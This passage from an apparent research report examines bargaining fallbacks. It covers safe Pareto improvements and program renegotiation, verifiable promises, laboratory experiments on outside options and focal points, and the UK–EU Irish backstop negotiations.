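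Each player submits a program that reads the other's code and then picks a slot. Player 1 might expect player 2 to submit a flexible program, which picks slot 1 if the other program always does, and slot 2 otherwise. The best reply to this flexible program is to always pick slot 1. If the only alternative is that player 2 always picks slot 2, player 1 should insist on slot 1 whenever it thinks the flexible program is more than one-third likely. Player 2 can reason the same way about slot 2. If both are optimistic enough, both insist and get nothing, even though they could have met in slot 3.

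Both players do their best given their beliefs, but those beliefs are wrong. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this a subjective equilibrium, a weaker condition than Nash equilibrium.

### Renegotiating after the demands collide

DiGiovanni and colleagues propose adding a renegotiation step to whatever program a player would otherwise have used, which they call the default program:

1. Check whether the other program can also renegotiate. If it can't, run the default program.
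2. If it can, work out what the two default programs would have done against each other.
3. If that outcome is inefficient, look for an improvement that both programs accept.
4. If there is one, carry it out. If not, keep the default outcome.

Renegotiation leaves the original demands in place. In an extreme example from DiGiovanni, one party demands half of what is at stake, while the other demands 80% and threatens to trigger a doomsday device. With renegotiation, they still fail to agree, but they then fight without the device.

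The players may insist on different improvements, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call the selection problem. In a variant of their desert example, two improvements avoid the war, but one also lets Aliceland annex the desert peacefully. Aliceland prefers that one, and Bobbesia prefers the other. They suggest that a country could accept whichever improvement its opponent demands, since in many cases any of them would be better for it than war. They also think a symmetric improvement might be a natural choice in a symmetric game.

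DiGiovanni and colleagues have a partial solution that requires less compliance. Each program announces a set of acceptable outcomes instead of a single one. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap, chosen so that no other outcome there would be better for one player without being worse for the other. The players have to use the same rule, but they have no reason to disagree about which one, because each can adjust its set to get the same result under a different rule.

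In the meeting example, the lowest payoff player 2 gets in any efficient outcome is 1, in slot 1. Player 1 can therefore safely offer any mixture of slots 1 and 3, which gives player 2 exactly 1 and player 1 between 1 and 3. Player 2 can likewise offer any mixture of slots 2 and 3, with the payoffs reversed. The two sets overlap only at slot 3, so the players meet then and get 1 each instead of nothing.

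The offer is safe because it leaves player 2 no better off than giving in completely would. If player 1 also offered an even mixture of slots 1 and 2, worth 2 to each player, then a player 2 who would otherwise have accepted slot 1 would have a reason to refuse it. Player 1 may therefore prefer not to make this more generous offer.

Player 1's set must also depend on player 2's program. Suppose that against one version of player 2's program, renegotiation would lead to (0.5, 0.5). Adding (1, 1) to the set would then help both players. Against another version, renegotiation would lead to (1.5, 0.6). If player 1 added (1, 1) here, the rule might select it, leaving player 1 with 0.5 less. Player 1 should therefore add only outcomes that are at least as good for it as what it would otherwise have got against that program. In the second case, these are the outcomes that give player 2 exactly 1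 and player 1 at least 1.5.

By the main theorem, under certain assumptions, each player does at least as well by its own estimate if it adds the outcomes described here. If both add them, each gets at least its lowest payoff across all efficient outcomes. Rabin found the same lower bound for players who talk for a long time and know each other's strategies, but here the players may be badly mistaken about those strategies.

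In Press or Yield, the lowest payoff either player gets in an efficient outcome is 2, so renegotiation replaces (0,0) with at least (2,2). For example, a lottery in which both yield one time in three and both press otherwise gives (2,2). With a 10% risk of breakdown, two players who would both have pressed after a breakdown can each expect 6.5 instead of 6.3.

The floor helps only if conflict is worse than complete surrender. If two players divide 14 units and get nothing if they disagree, one efficient division gives player 1 everything and another gives player 2 everything. Each player's floor is then 0, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement.

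More rounds of renegotiation do not necessarily raise the floor. In an earlier version of their paper, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) consider players who must make some improvement in every round. If each believes that the other will probably offer almost everything in the last round, both make tiny concessions while they wait and finish barely above the floor.

### What the guarantee assumes

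The model assumes that the players know each other's payoffs, submit their programs independently, and can read each other's code exactly. They must also be able to tell that a program has the right structure and predict how it would have responded to a different program. DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are idealised, but suggest that the ideas could apply to climate laws that take effect only if other countries pass certain laws, or to smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that carry out agreements automatically.

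Exact verification matters because a player needs to know that its opponent isn't bargaining harder in response to the offer to renegotiate. Two countries exchanging draft laws could check the text, but would find it much harder to check what each would have drafted in other circumstances.

The theorem also needs assumptions about beliefs. Each player must be certain that a program that won't renegotiate treats a renegotiating program no worse than it would treat that program's default. Each player must also be certain that adding the safe outcomes won't make its opponent withdraw offers, on the argument that the opponent would gain nothing by doing so. Finally, players must include extra outcomes when they expect to do equally well with or without them.

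DiGiovanni now acknowledges a flaw in this argument that Lukas Finnveden pointed out. The published program offers the floor to any opponent that uses the same kind of renegotiation, however aggressively it bargains. Suppose player 2 in the meeting example could accept (2,2) or hold out for (1,3) and hope that player 1 gives in. If failure means getting nothing, holding out is better than accepting only when its chance of success is above two in three. If player 1's program guarantees player 2 a payoff of 1, holding out is better when that chance is above one in two. So player 2 may have a reason to punish the offer after all.

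The proposed fix is to offer the floor only to opponents who don't bargain harder because of it. If player 2 bargained harder, they would then lose the protection that made doing so attractive. DiGiovanni thinks this fix looks straightforward but hasn't yet confirmed formally that it works, so the theorem's central assumption about beliefs remains in doubt for the program as published.

### Promises that others can check afterwards

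Reading a rival's code may be impossible, and a government can't easily prove how it has told a commission to think. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) study promises that others can check by watching what the players do, so that a court or the players' reputations could enforce them.

In one example, two countries dispute a newly navigable seaway. By default, each claims the disputed part, either by announcing its claim or by sending its navy. If both announce, they share control and get 2 each. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If both send navies, each loses 10. Agreeing on a single outcome or lottery would give them at most 7 in total, so no such plan will satisfy both if each expects to get close to 5 by default.

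Instead, each country secretly writes "announce" or "navy" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together. This is a token game, which has no consequences of its own, but the countries have promised in advance to respond to each result with a particular action or lottery.

| What the countries write | Payoffs by default | Payoffs with the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both write "announce" | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
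| Only country 1 writes "navy" | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Only country 2 writes "navy" | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both write "navy" | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

The extra value comes from outcomes the countries would normally avoid. If both claim the whole seaway, one with its navy and the other by announcement, they get 8 and −1. Neither would do this alone, because claiming the other's territory causes an international outcry. But a lottery that gives country 1 the role worth 8 with probability 2/3, and country 2 that role otherwise, has an expected value of 5 for country 1 and 2 for country 2.

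Every payoff in the token game is 0.6 times the default payoff plus 2, so the countries should write down whatever they would otherwise have done. Each country does at least as well as it would have by default, and nobody needs to inspect the countries' reasoning. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 for the last outcome, but their formula gives −4, which is the expected payoff of an even lottery between joint control and war.)

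This method doesn't work for Press or Yield. The outcomes (7,2) and (2,7) are already efficient, so a safe token game would have to leave both unchanged. Any rescaling that leaves payoffs of 7 and 2 unchanged also leaves 0 unchanged, so the players can't improve on (0,0) this way. They could replace that outcome alone if each could prove what it would have done by default. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that if all players can prove this, a safe improvement exists whenever default play might lead to an inefficient outcome. Players can rarely prove this, though one might be able to if it had publicly planned to follow a forthcoming recommendation.

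They also study disarmament, in which players promise not to use certain actions. How hard it is to find an improvement depends on the kind of promise:

| Question | Computational difficulty |
|---|---|
| Does a given disarmament make everyone safely better off? | As hard as telling whether two networks are identical apart from their labels |
| Does any such disarmament exist? | NP-complete |
| Is there a suitable token game with lotteries? | Polynomial time |
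| Is there one without lotteries? | Polynomial time for a fixed number of players |
| Can one player improve matters by changing its proven default? | NP-hard |
| Can all players do so together? | Polynomial time |

Problems solvable in polynomial time remain manageable as the game grows, but no known method is fast on every large case of an NP-complete or NP-hard problem. The problem posed by Oesterheld and Conitzer's delegation method is also NP-complete, under their two assumptions about how delegates play. These results matter little when two parties have four options each and could check every possibility by hand, but they could matter in negotiations with many connected issues.

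### Comparing fallbacks without predicting play

The same reasoning can help someone choose between two games without knowing how the players would play either. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, give an example with three versions of Chicken. The first has an extra action that no sensible player would use. The second leaves it out, and the third doubles the second's payoffs and adds 4. Each outcome of the first game therefore corresponds to an outcome of the third that is better for both players. An outsider who wants to help them should choose the third game, whichever equilibrium they would play.

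With arbitrary assumptions about how games correspond, deciding whether one game is safely better than another is co-NP-complete, so again no known method is fast in every large case. But under a condition that the usual assumptions satisfy, simple chains of inference like this one find every safe improvement in polynomial time.

Two parties could use this method to compare possible fallbacks, but a fallback that is safely better for both can still give one of them a worse settlement. Suppose they could halve every payoff in Press or Yield and add 3.5. The outcome (7,2) would become (7, 4.5), and (0,0) would become (3.5, 3.5), so nobody would be worse off after a breakdown. But if player 1 had expected a breakdown to lead to (7,2), its settlement would fall from 9.5 to 8.25, because its fallback advantage over player 2 would shrink. With a 10% risk of breakdown, its expected payoff would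 fall from 9.25 to about 8.1, so it would refuse the change unless player 2 promised to bargain as before.

### When cheaper breakdown raises demands

Even if the parties promise to keep their original demands, they may choose more aggressive demands in the first place because they expect breakdown to be less harmful. DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, in which insured people take more risks.

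Suppose two parties are dividing 100 units. Party 1 can demand 50, which party 2 will certainly accept, or 60, which party 2 will accept 80% of the time. If breakdown leaves both with nothing, demanding 60 is worth 48 on average, so party 1 demands 50. If a safe Pareto improvement gives each party 20 after a breakdown, demanding 60 is worth 52 on average, so party 1 demands 60 and party 2's expected payoff falls from 50 to 36. The improvement is safe for any given pair of demands, but party 2 would have been better off if it had not been available.

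A party will therefore want some assurance about its opponent's demands before it takes part. DiGiovanni considers two conditions:

- **Participation independence:** a party makes the same demand as it would have made if its opponent had not taken part.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** a party makes the same demand as it would have made if it had known beforehand that its opponent would not take part.

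If party 1 locks in a demand of 60 before learning whether party 2 will take part, it meets the first condition, because the demand stays at 60 either way. It fails the second, because it would have demanded only 50 if it had known that party 2 would stay out.

In the model with programs, participation independence holds automatically because the players choose their programs independently. Taking part then can't leave a player worse off than refusing would. But both players may already have raised their demands because each expected the other to take part. The theorem's floor therefore limits the damage from a clash but doesn't rule out more frequent clashes.

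DiGiovanni finds the case for requiring foreknowledge independence less clear, though some researchers consider it important. One advantage is that a party who meets this condition doesn't become more dangerous to opponents who refuse to take part. The Center still has to define both conditions precisely and work out when the difference between them matters.

The answer could affect the order in which parties make commitments. An agent that adopts a surrogate goal before setting its demands has something to lose if an opponent carries out a threat against that goal. But if it sets its demands first, it can be reckless, knowing that future threats will target something it doesn't care about. Surrogate goals may therefore work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment.

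The agenda leaves several other questions open. Unpublished work suggests that the main argument doesn't need simultaneous commitments, but DiGiovanni wants to check this, since a party that commits first could influence the other's choice. Parties might also rely on crude signals, such as whether an opponent uses safe Pareto improvements at all, and bargain harder against anyone who does. Surrogate goals might reduce the need to verify what an opponent would have done in other circumstances, because checking that the goal had changed could be enough.

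A party can also rule out these improvements by accident. DiGiovanni imagines developers adopting a seemingly prudent rule that an AI system may not change its values without human approval. If a war killed everyone who could give approval, the system could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The Center plans to test whether current AI models endorse irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives.

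## Laboratory experiments on fallbacks, focal points and talk

In theory, a player with a better fallback gets a better settlement, and two players may arrive at a fallback by choosing whatever stands out or by talking. Economists have tested parts of this theory by having pairs of people, mostly students, bargain over small sums of real money.

### How far fallbacks move settlements

In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the common shortcut of treating an outside offer as the disagreement payoff in the Nash solution. Suppose two equally patient players are dividing 14 units, and player 1 can leave at any time for an outside offer worth 5. Player 1 would get 7 without the offer, so a threat to leave for 5 isn't believable and shouldn't change the deal, but the shortcut predicts that player 1 gets 9.5. If the offer were worth 9, player 2 would have to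 match it, but player 1 would still get only 9, not the 11.5 that the shortcut predicts. In the experiment, this strategic reasoning predicted outcomes well compared with the shortcut.

That result concerns options a player has to choose, but both players get their fallbacks automatically when a deadline passes or the talks collapse. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position*, studied fallbacks of this kind with 176 people at the University of Aberdeen. The subjects earned their fallbacks by converting strings of letters into numbers for five minutes, at £0.15 a string. They then bargained in pairs over £10, knowing both fallbacks. In half the pairs, each person made one demand at the same time, and both got their fallbacks if the demands came to more than £10. The other pairs had two minutes to exchange offers but couldn't send other messages.

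By the settlement formula, raising a player's own fallback by £1 and lowering the other player's by £1 should together add £1 to its settlement. The actual responses, as a share of that prediction, were smaller:

| | Neither fallback above £5 | One fallback above £5 |
|---|---|---|
| **One simultaneous demand each** | 27% | 70% |
| **Two minutes of offers** | 67% | 82% |

Only the 82% is statistically compatible with a full response. The others seem to fall short because of the equal split. When neither fallback was above £5, 54% of the agreements reached through simultaneous demands and 42% of those reached through offers were equal splits. When one player's fallback was above £5, these figures fell to 5% and 8%.

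If these estimates carry over to Press or Yield, the fallback (7,2) is worth less to player 1 than it is in theory. Player 1's 7 is exactly half of the 14-unit contract, on the border between the two columns. With two minutes of offers, player 1 would get about 8.7 to 9.1 instead of 9.5. That is still well above 7, so player 2 would have good reason to object to the fallback.

Bargaining also often broke down. Every pair could gain from a deal, but a fifth of those who could exchange offers failed to agree, as did 38% of those who made simultaneous demands. The 10% risk of breakdown used in the Press or Yield examples may therefore be too low for some kinds of bargaining.

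Anbarci and Feltovich had expected people to use a bargaining advantage more forcefully if they had earned it. In their earlier experiment, where the computer drew the fallbacks at random, responses were about 40% of the predicted size with simultaneous demands and 60% with offers. The comparison is loose, but Feltovich later tested the effect of earning fallbacks directly and found that it increased responses slightly.

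Social pressure can matter much more. Anbarci and Feltovich describe experiments from the 1980s by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer, in which one person could get roughly 80% of the money by refusing to agree. The subjects bargained face to face, and many of those with the better fallback accepted an equal split. In a later version, subjects who had earned the better fallback in a game of skill and were told that using it was acceptable still received less than that fallback on average.

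### Coordinating on what stands out

Schelling thought that players with opposed interests would often follow an obvious cue, even one that favoured the other side. Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich tested this in 2008 with a simple game, which Isoni and colleagues describe in their survey. Two players each chose X or Y without communicating. They got nothing unless their choices matched, in which case one player got $5 and the other got $5 or slightly more. When the amounts differed, X favoured one player and Y the other.

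| Payoffs if the choices match | Players choosing X | Chance that two random players match |
|---|---|---|
| $5 each | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 52% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 48% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 48% | 47% |

When the payoffs differed by ten cents, players matched less than half the time, which is worse than if they had tossed coins. When the larger payoff was $5.10, the players whom X favoured chose it less often than the others did. When it was $6 or $10, most players in both roles chose the option that paid them more. Melanie Parravano and Odile Poulsen later divided the payoffs by ten or tripled them. Higher stakes made people more likely to follow the label when their interests agreed, but not when they conflicted.

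In 2013 Isoni, Poulsen, Sugden and Tsutsui got better results from a game that looks more like bargaining. Two players see a board with a "base" for each of them and two discs worth money. Each privately claims one or more discs. If they both claim the same disc, they both get nothing. Otherwise, each keeps what they claimed. In some games each base had a disc near it, while in others the discs were equally far from both bases.

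| Values of the two discs | Share of the money earned, one disc near each base | Share earned without that cue |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84% | 47% |
| 6 and 5 | 65% | 49% |
| 8 and 3 | 51% | 46% |
| 10 and 1 | 37% | 35% |

Closeness helped at 6 and 5 and at 8 and 3, but made no significant difference at 10 and 1. The 6-and-5 game can be roughly compared with Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich's game at $6 and $5. Their players would have matched only 46% of the time, while players at the bargaining table agreed often enough to earn 65% of the money.

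The kind of cue probably explains much of this gap. Both players can treat the label X as irrelevant because it doesn't belong to either of them, whereas a disc next to one player's base looks like that player's disc. *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) adds that its game is more like real bargaining because players claim particular objects and can leave some of the money unclaimed. Forcing players to claim exactly one disc made closeness a somewhat less effective cue.

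This suggests that existing possessions are more likely to work as a fallback than arbitrary labels. But the payoffs of 7 and 2 in Press or Yield are more lopsided than 8 and 3, where closeness helped only a little. A cue would probably have to be stronger than a disc's position to settle who yields.

Conflict over who gets the larger share hinders agreement more than unequal payoffs themselves do. Isoni and colleagues also report a "pizza night" game, in which the same player earns more whichever way the two coordinate. One player might get 17 and the other 4 wherever they meet, so they have no reason to disagree about where to go. Players agreed more often in this game than when each had a different favourite, even with payoffs as unequal as 17 and 4.

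The 2019 experiment hid some of the payoffs to test whether people follow a cue more readily when they don't know whether their interests conflict. Players who knew only what each disc was worth to themselves coordinated no better than players who knew they were in conflict, and possibly worse. They seem to have found it hard to ignore their own payoffs. Players who didn't know which disc was worth more to anyone did better, but not as well as players who knew that the discs were equally valuable. Two parties who are unsure of each other's payoffs therefore can't count on that uncertainty to make a focal point more effective.

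An equal option can greatly help players coordinate if nobody gives up much by choosing it. In a game that Isoni and colleagues cite, players could coordinate on (10,9), (9,10) or (9,9), and 69% chose the equal outcome. When the third option was (9,8), only 5.6% chose it, although it was still the odd one out. So players are drawn to a symmetric fallback, but in Press or Yield the obvious one, (6,6), isn't an equilibrium.

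In all these experiments individuals make the decisions, but many real negotiators act for a committee or a government. Stefania Sitzia and Jiwei Zheng had people decide in pairs and found that the pairs chose the focal option more often than individuals did, especially when payoff differences were small.

### What changes when players can negotiate

Isoni and his co-authors repeated the bargaining-table experiment in 2014 with 90 seconds of open negotiation, during which each player could see and respond to the other's claims. Closeness now mattered much less. The players rarely left money unclaimed, and they looked for the most equal of the divisions that used up all the money. A disc's position affected who got the larger share only if several of those divisions tied for most equal.

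This makes sense because players who can revise their claims don't need a cue to avoid a clash. They can try a division, see that the other side objects, and try another. Players who choose once without communicating can't do this, and parties who carry out a fallback after they have stopped talking are closer to that situation. Position and precedent may therefore affect what people do after a breakdown more than they affect the deal itself.

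Talks can still fail when more than one division looks fair. Crawford describes the lottery-ticket experiments by Alvin Roth and his collaborators, where one person typically stood to win $5 and the other $20. The $20 player could argue for splitting the 100 tickets equally, which gave both the same chance of winning. The $5 player could argue for getting 80 tickets, which made their expected winnings equal. Pairs in which each player knew only their own prize almost always split the tickets 50–50. When both knew both prizes, the agreements averaged about halfway between these two divisions and varied much more.

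Disagreements were most common when both players knew enough to apply more than one standard, or when they weren't sure what the other knew. This supports the worry that two clear but rival focal points can lead to disagreement. Some players also kept quiet to protect a favourable standard. When only the $20 player knew both prizes, that player usually refused to reveal their own prize. Many $5 players voiced suspicions of unfair treatment, but most settled for 50–50.

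Bolton and Karagözoğlu (2016), in *On the influence of hard leverage in a soft leverage bargaining game*, let one side in this kind of dispute commit to a final offer. At Pennsylvania State University, 172 subjects played department heads dividing a salary budget. The better performer had received 75% of the budget in the past. The subjects took a general knowledge quiz to determine the better performer, then bargained under one of three procedures. Some pairs exchanged offers and written messages for up to ten minutes. In others, the better performer could also end the talks at any time with a final offer. In the rest, the better performer made a single offer. If a pair failed to agree, both got nothing.

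The opening offers reflected the two available arguments, one for a 50–50 split and one for 75–25. The power to commit mattered later, when players were more likely to concede if their opponent could make a final offer. But most settlements stayed between the two splits. Under standard theory, whoever could make a final offer would get nearly everything, because a purely selfish opponent should accept almost any positive amount. Precedent and ideas of fairness seem to limit how far people use their commitment power, just as the equal split limits how far they use a good fallback.

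### Letting one player speak

Talk has succeeded most clearly in games where only one side can use it. Russell Cooper, Douglas DeJong, Robert Forsythe and Thomas Ross studied the Battle of the Sexes, the game that Pat and Chris played over their evening out. In the researchers' 1993 version, which Isoni and colleagues review, one player got 600 points and the other 200 if they coordinated, and both got nothing if they didn't.

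| Version | How often the players reached player 1's favourite outcome |
|---|---|
| No messages | 19% |
| Player 1 chooses first, but player 2 doesn't see the choice | 62% |
| Player 1 could have taken 100 points for each player instead | 63% |
| Player 1 sends a message that binds nobody | 96% |

The 19% is almost exactly what the mixed equilibrium predicts. There, each player insists on their favourite three times in four, so player 1 insists and player 2 gives way in 3/16 (18.75%) of cases. A one-way message nearly eliminates the problem, as Farrell's model of a single speaker suggests.

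Much of the improvement doesn't depend on the message, though. Having player 1 choose first, without the other player seeing the choice, raised the figure to 62%. So did giving player 1 an option with no good reason to take it, since player 1 would get more than 100 from either way of coordinating. Both changes seem to work by making player 1 stand out. In a dispute over a fallback, the players could perhaps agree that whoever made the first written proposal would press and the other would yield, but if they knew this beforehand, both would want to write first.

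Conventions about who gives way can also be unfair. Håkan Holm told Swedish students whether their partner in a Battle of the Sexes game was a man or a woman. Both men and women insisted on their favourite outcome more often when their partner was a woman. This helped mixed pairs coordinate, to the women's disadvantage, but made two women more likely to clash. In an American sample, Holm found the effect among women but not among men.

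One-way talk is a poor model for a dispute in which both sides can speak. Rabin's theorem guarantees each player only the payoff from its worst efficient equilibrium after a long conversation. Some of Roth's pairs failed to agree even though they could exchange messages freely on most topics, but they were negotiating a binding deal, so their failures are only indirect evidence about talk over a fallback.

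### Paying for a better fallback

In most of these experiments, the experimenter sets the fallback. Clarke and Sopher (2017), in *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus*, let their subjects influence it, at a cost. They ran the experiment with 107 students at Rutgers University, who played 12 rounds:

1. Each player divides some units between "defense" and a joint fund. In the basic version both start with five units.
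2. The experimenter adds one unit to the joint fund, and the players demand shares of it.
3. If the demands are too high, each player can accept what the other's demand leaves.
4. If neither does, a random draw gives the whole fund to one player. In the simplest version, a player's chance of winning equals its share of the total defense spending.

The game tests Koons's objection to Buchanan's starting point, that people will waste resources on improving their fallbacks. Risk-neutral players should put three of their five units into defense. The subjects put in 3.33 on average, which was not significantly more than three. This left the average pair with about 4.3 units to divide, compared with 11 if neither had spent anything on defense.

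When one player had seven units and the other three, both were predicted to spend three, but the richer player spent 4.38 and the poorer one 2.12. The poorer players therefore made themselves weaker than they had to be. Subjects with equal resources didn't spend more in a second version, where extra defense spending improved a player's chances more sharply.

Once the fallback was in place, players were more willing to compromise than the theory predicts. If players are risk-neutral, the theory predicts that every round ends in a random draw, but 40% of rounds ended without one. In about half of these, the players made compatible demands from the start. In another 23%, a player accepted less than the draw would have given them on average. Clarke and Sopher considered generosity and dislike of risk as explanations. Choices in a separate lottery task designed to measure attitudes to risk didn't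 predict who compromised.

In Nash's threat model, a player can threaten to hurt the other without using up any of the surplus, but in this experiment preparing for conflict uses up surplus even if the players then agree. The results show that people will give up some of the surplus for a better fallback, but not whether they would choose threats that hurt both sides.

### Tossing a coin instead of fighting

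Two experiments come closer to letting players arrange their own way out of a breakdown. In *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution*, Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues (2013) had 198 students dispute a prize worth $1 in each of 30 rounds, always with the same partner. The default was a contest in which each player spent money to improve their chance of winning. In equilibrium, each player spends 25 cents and expects a net gain of 25 cents. A fair coin toss would save the money spent on the contest, but nothing forced the loser to accept the result, and the loser could expect to gain 25 cents by insisting on a contest.

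In theory, the loser should always refuse. In the experiment, many didn't.

| How the players reach the coin toss | Pairs that look at the toss | Losers who accept it | Rounds without a contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The experimenter tosses it for them | 100% | 58% | 54% |
| Both must choose it, free | 71% | 61% | 41% |
| Both must choose it, for 5 cents each | 26% | 78% | 20% |

Charging for the coin toss made losers more likely to honour it, probably because people who didn't intend to were less willing to pay. But the charge deterred so many pairs from using it that the total number of contests rose.

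This is encouraging for players of Press or Yield who use a coin to choose between (7,2) and (2,7), because the loser in that game has a reason to honour the result. Honouring it was much harder in the experiment, yet more than half the losers did so. Repetition may explain much of this, because someone who accepted a loss could hope that the same partner would accept one next time, which parties who meet only once cannot.

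A coin toss is harder to arrange when one side expects to do well without it. Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2013) studied this in *When Parity Promotes Peace*, using 180 students, a similar contest and a coin toss that was binding once both players had agreed to it. A player with a four-to-one advantage in strength expects 64 francs (the laboratory currency) from fighting over a prize of 100 but only 50 from a coin toss, and so should refuse the toss. With a three-to-two advantage, the stronger player expects only 36 from fighting and should accept.

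The coin reduced but didn't eliminate conflict between the more evenly matched players. It also reduced conflict when one player was four times as strong, which the theory doesn't predict. The weaker players almost always chose the coin, so the reduction means that some stronger players agreed to it against their own financial interest. A player 1 who expects (7,2) in Press or Yield should likewise refuse a coin toss over the fallback, but some people might accept.

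### An experiment on agreeing first

None of these experiments has the players agree on a fallback and then bargain over a separate deal. Kimbrough's coin replaces the settlement, and the contest remains the fixed fallback. An experiment by Sven Fischer, Werner Güth and Kerstin Pull, described by Anbarci and Feltovich, has two levels of fallback but no prior agreement. Each player submits an ambitious demand and a more modest one. If the ambitious demands clash, the players get their modest demands, and if those clash too, they get fixed disagreement payoffs. The ambitious demands changed with the fixed payoffs about 71% as much as predicted, and the modest ones about 78%. So the last fallback influences the level above it, as the theory of step-by-step bargaining implies.

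A direct test could use Press or Yield with a contract worth £14. Pairs would have a few minutes to divide the £14, and the experimenter would assign them to one of four conditions:

- The experimenter fixes the fallback at (7,2), (2,7) or (6,6).
- The players play Press or Yield if the talks fail, and can't discuss it beforehand.
- Before the talks, the players can agree on what to do after a breakdown, but either can ignore the agreement.
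- They can make the same agreement, and the computer carries it out.

Comparing the first two conditions would show whether uncertainty about the fallback causes breakdowns by itself. The third and fourth would show whether agreeing first helps, and whether the agreement needs enforcement. Some pairs could begin with several rounds in which the computer always makes the same player yield, to test whether a precedent helps them agree or gives them something else to argue about.

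The experimenter would need to choose the risk of breakdown carefully. If the computer cancels 10% of signed contracts and sends those players to the fallback, agreeing on (6,6) instead of relying on the mixed equilibrium is worth only about 13p to each player, too little to notice. If it cancels half, agreeing on (6,6) is worth 67p. The choice between (7,2) and (2,7) is worth £5 to each player at either risk. If people respond to these incentives, they should agree on an even-handed fallback more often when breakdown is more likely.

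### Small stakes and a guaranteed fallback

Even a well-designed version of this experiment would leave out much of what makes real fallbacks hard to settle. Anbarci and Feltovich's subjects took home about £13 to £19 on average, and Kimbrough's subjects disputed one dollar at a time. People may give up £1 for fairness when they wouldn't give up a factory or a piece of territory. Parravano and Poulsen's tripled payoffs are a useful check, but the sums were still small.

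The experimenter also guarantees the fallback. When talks fail in the laboratory, the computer pays the disagreement payoffs or runs the contest, and nobody can refuse to carry out a threat, restart the talks or take revenge later. The losers in Kimbrough's first experiment could ignore the coin but not the contest that followed. Outside the laboratory, a union that threatens to strike still has to get its members to walk out, and the firm knows this when it decides how seriously to take the threat.

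## Negotiations in which the parties fixed a fallback in advance

Negotiators outside the laboratory sometimes write down a fallback before their main talks begin, although they have no experimenter to carry it out. The UK and the European Union did this for the Irish border, and the US Congress did it for the federal budget. The parties to the war in Bosnia could not agree who should hold the town of Brčko, so they left the decision to an arbitrator.

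### The Irish backstop

The UK's decision to leave the EU threatened to bring back checks on the land border between Northern Ireland, which is part of the UK, and the Republic of Ireland, which remained in the EU. Both sides wanted to keep the border open to protect the 1998 peace settlement, the Good Friday Agreement. A trade deal might have made checks unnecessary, but the EU would not discuss trade until the two sides had made progress on the border and other terms of exit. So before the trade talks started, they had to decide what would happen if those talks failed.

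The UK and the EU fixed a fallback for the Irish border in a joint report of 8 December 2017, which Euronews printed in *Full text* (2017). The UK intended to keep the border open through its overall relationship with the EU. If that proved impossible, it would propose solutions specific to Ireland. If the two sides could not agree on any, the UK would keep "full alignment" with the EU market and customs rules that supported the 1998 Good Friday Agreement and cross-border cooperation. This promise became known as the backstop.

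The two sides disagreed about the fallback from the start. Talks had failed four days earlier, mostly over alignment, the Luxembourg news outlet Delano reported. The final text also promised that, without agreed solutions, no new regulatory barriers would arise between Northern Ireland and the rest of the UK unless Northern Ireland's government and Assembly agreed to them. According to Delano, this seemed incompatible with the promise of alignment. Goods arriving from Great Britain would need checks if only Northern Ireland followed EU rules, but if the whole UK followed them, it would keep many of the rules it was leaving the EU to escape.

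The vague wording allowed everyone to sign, but it also let each government interpret the fallback differently. The Irish government told the Oireachtas (2017), Ireland's parliament, that there would be no hard border "in all eventualities". Lord Frost, who later negotiated for the UK, wrote in the foreword to Roderick Crawford's *The Northern Ireland Protocol* (2021) that the joint report arguably did more than any other text to shape the terms of exit. Frost was a partisan critic of the arrangements, but the events of the next two years largely support his judgement.

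In November 2018 the negotiators turned the promise into a draft treaty. Under the backstop, the whole UK would enter a single customs territory with the EU unless a later agreement replaced it, as Full Fact's *Is the backstop permanent or temporary?* (2018) explains. Both sides said they meant it to be temporary. But the UK's Attorney General, Geoffrey Cox, advised the cabinet that it would last indefinitely unless the two sides agreed on a replacement, because the UK had no right to leave it on its own. Cox also warned of a stalemate and long rounds of negotiation, according to the German broadcaster DW.

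This made the fallback a source of bargaining power. If the trade talks stalled, the EU would already have its open border and a protected market, while the UK would be tied to customs arrangements that many of its politicians wanted to leave. Critics in effect accused their own government of accepting player 1's position in the (2,7) fallback in Press or Yield before the main talks began. Theresa May's government replied that the EU would dislike the backstop too, since it gave British goods tariff-free access without free movement of people. If both sides disliked it equally, it would have favoured neither, but they had no agreed way to compare their dislike.

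Northern Ireland's Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), whose votes May needed for a majority, also objected to the backstop, because the party opposed anything that separated Northern Ireland from Great Britain. Its MP Nigel Dodds called the backstop "unacceptable" (The Irish News, 2018).

The House of Commons then voted repeatedly on the deal. These figures come mainly from the Institute for Government's *Parliament's 'meaningful vote' on Brexit*, with the first from UK Parliament (2019) and the Brady amendment's from the law firm Paul, Weiss (2019):

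| Date in 2019 | Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January | Let the UK leave the backstop unilaterally | 24 | 600 |
| 15 January | Approve May's deal | 202 | 432 |
| 29 January | Replace the backstop with "alternative arrangements" (the Brady amendment) | 317 | 301 |
| 12 March | Approve May's deal | 242 | 391 |
| 13 March | Reject leaving without a deal | 321 | 278 |
| 29 March | Approve the withdrawal treaty alone | 286 | 344 |

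Some MPs opposed the deal because they wanted a second referendum or closer ties with the EU, and others because they were content to leave without a deal. The Brady amendment is the clearest evidence that the backstop itself mattered, because a majority said it would accept the deal if alternative arrangements replaced the backstop. However, nobody had specified those arrangements, so each supporter could imagine a version that suited them.

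The EU refused to reopen the treaty. It offered further assurances, but in March Cox concluded that if the two sides simply could not agree, "the legal risk remains unchanged" (quoted in Irwin Mitchell's *Brexit and the Attorney-General's latest Legal Opinion*). MPs rejected the deal a second time.

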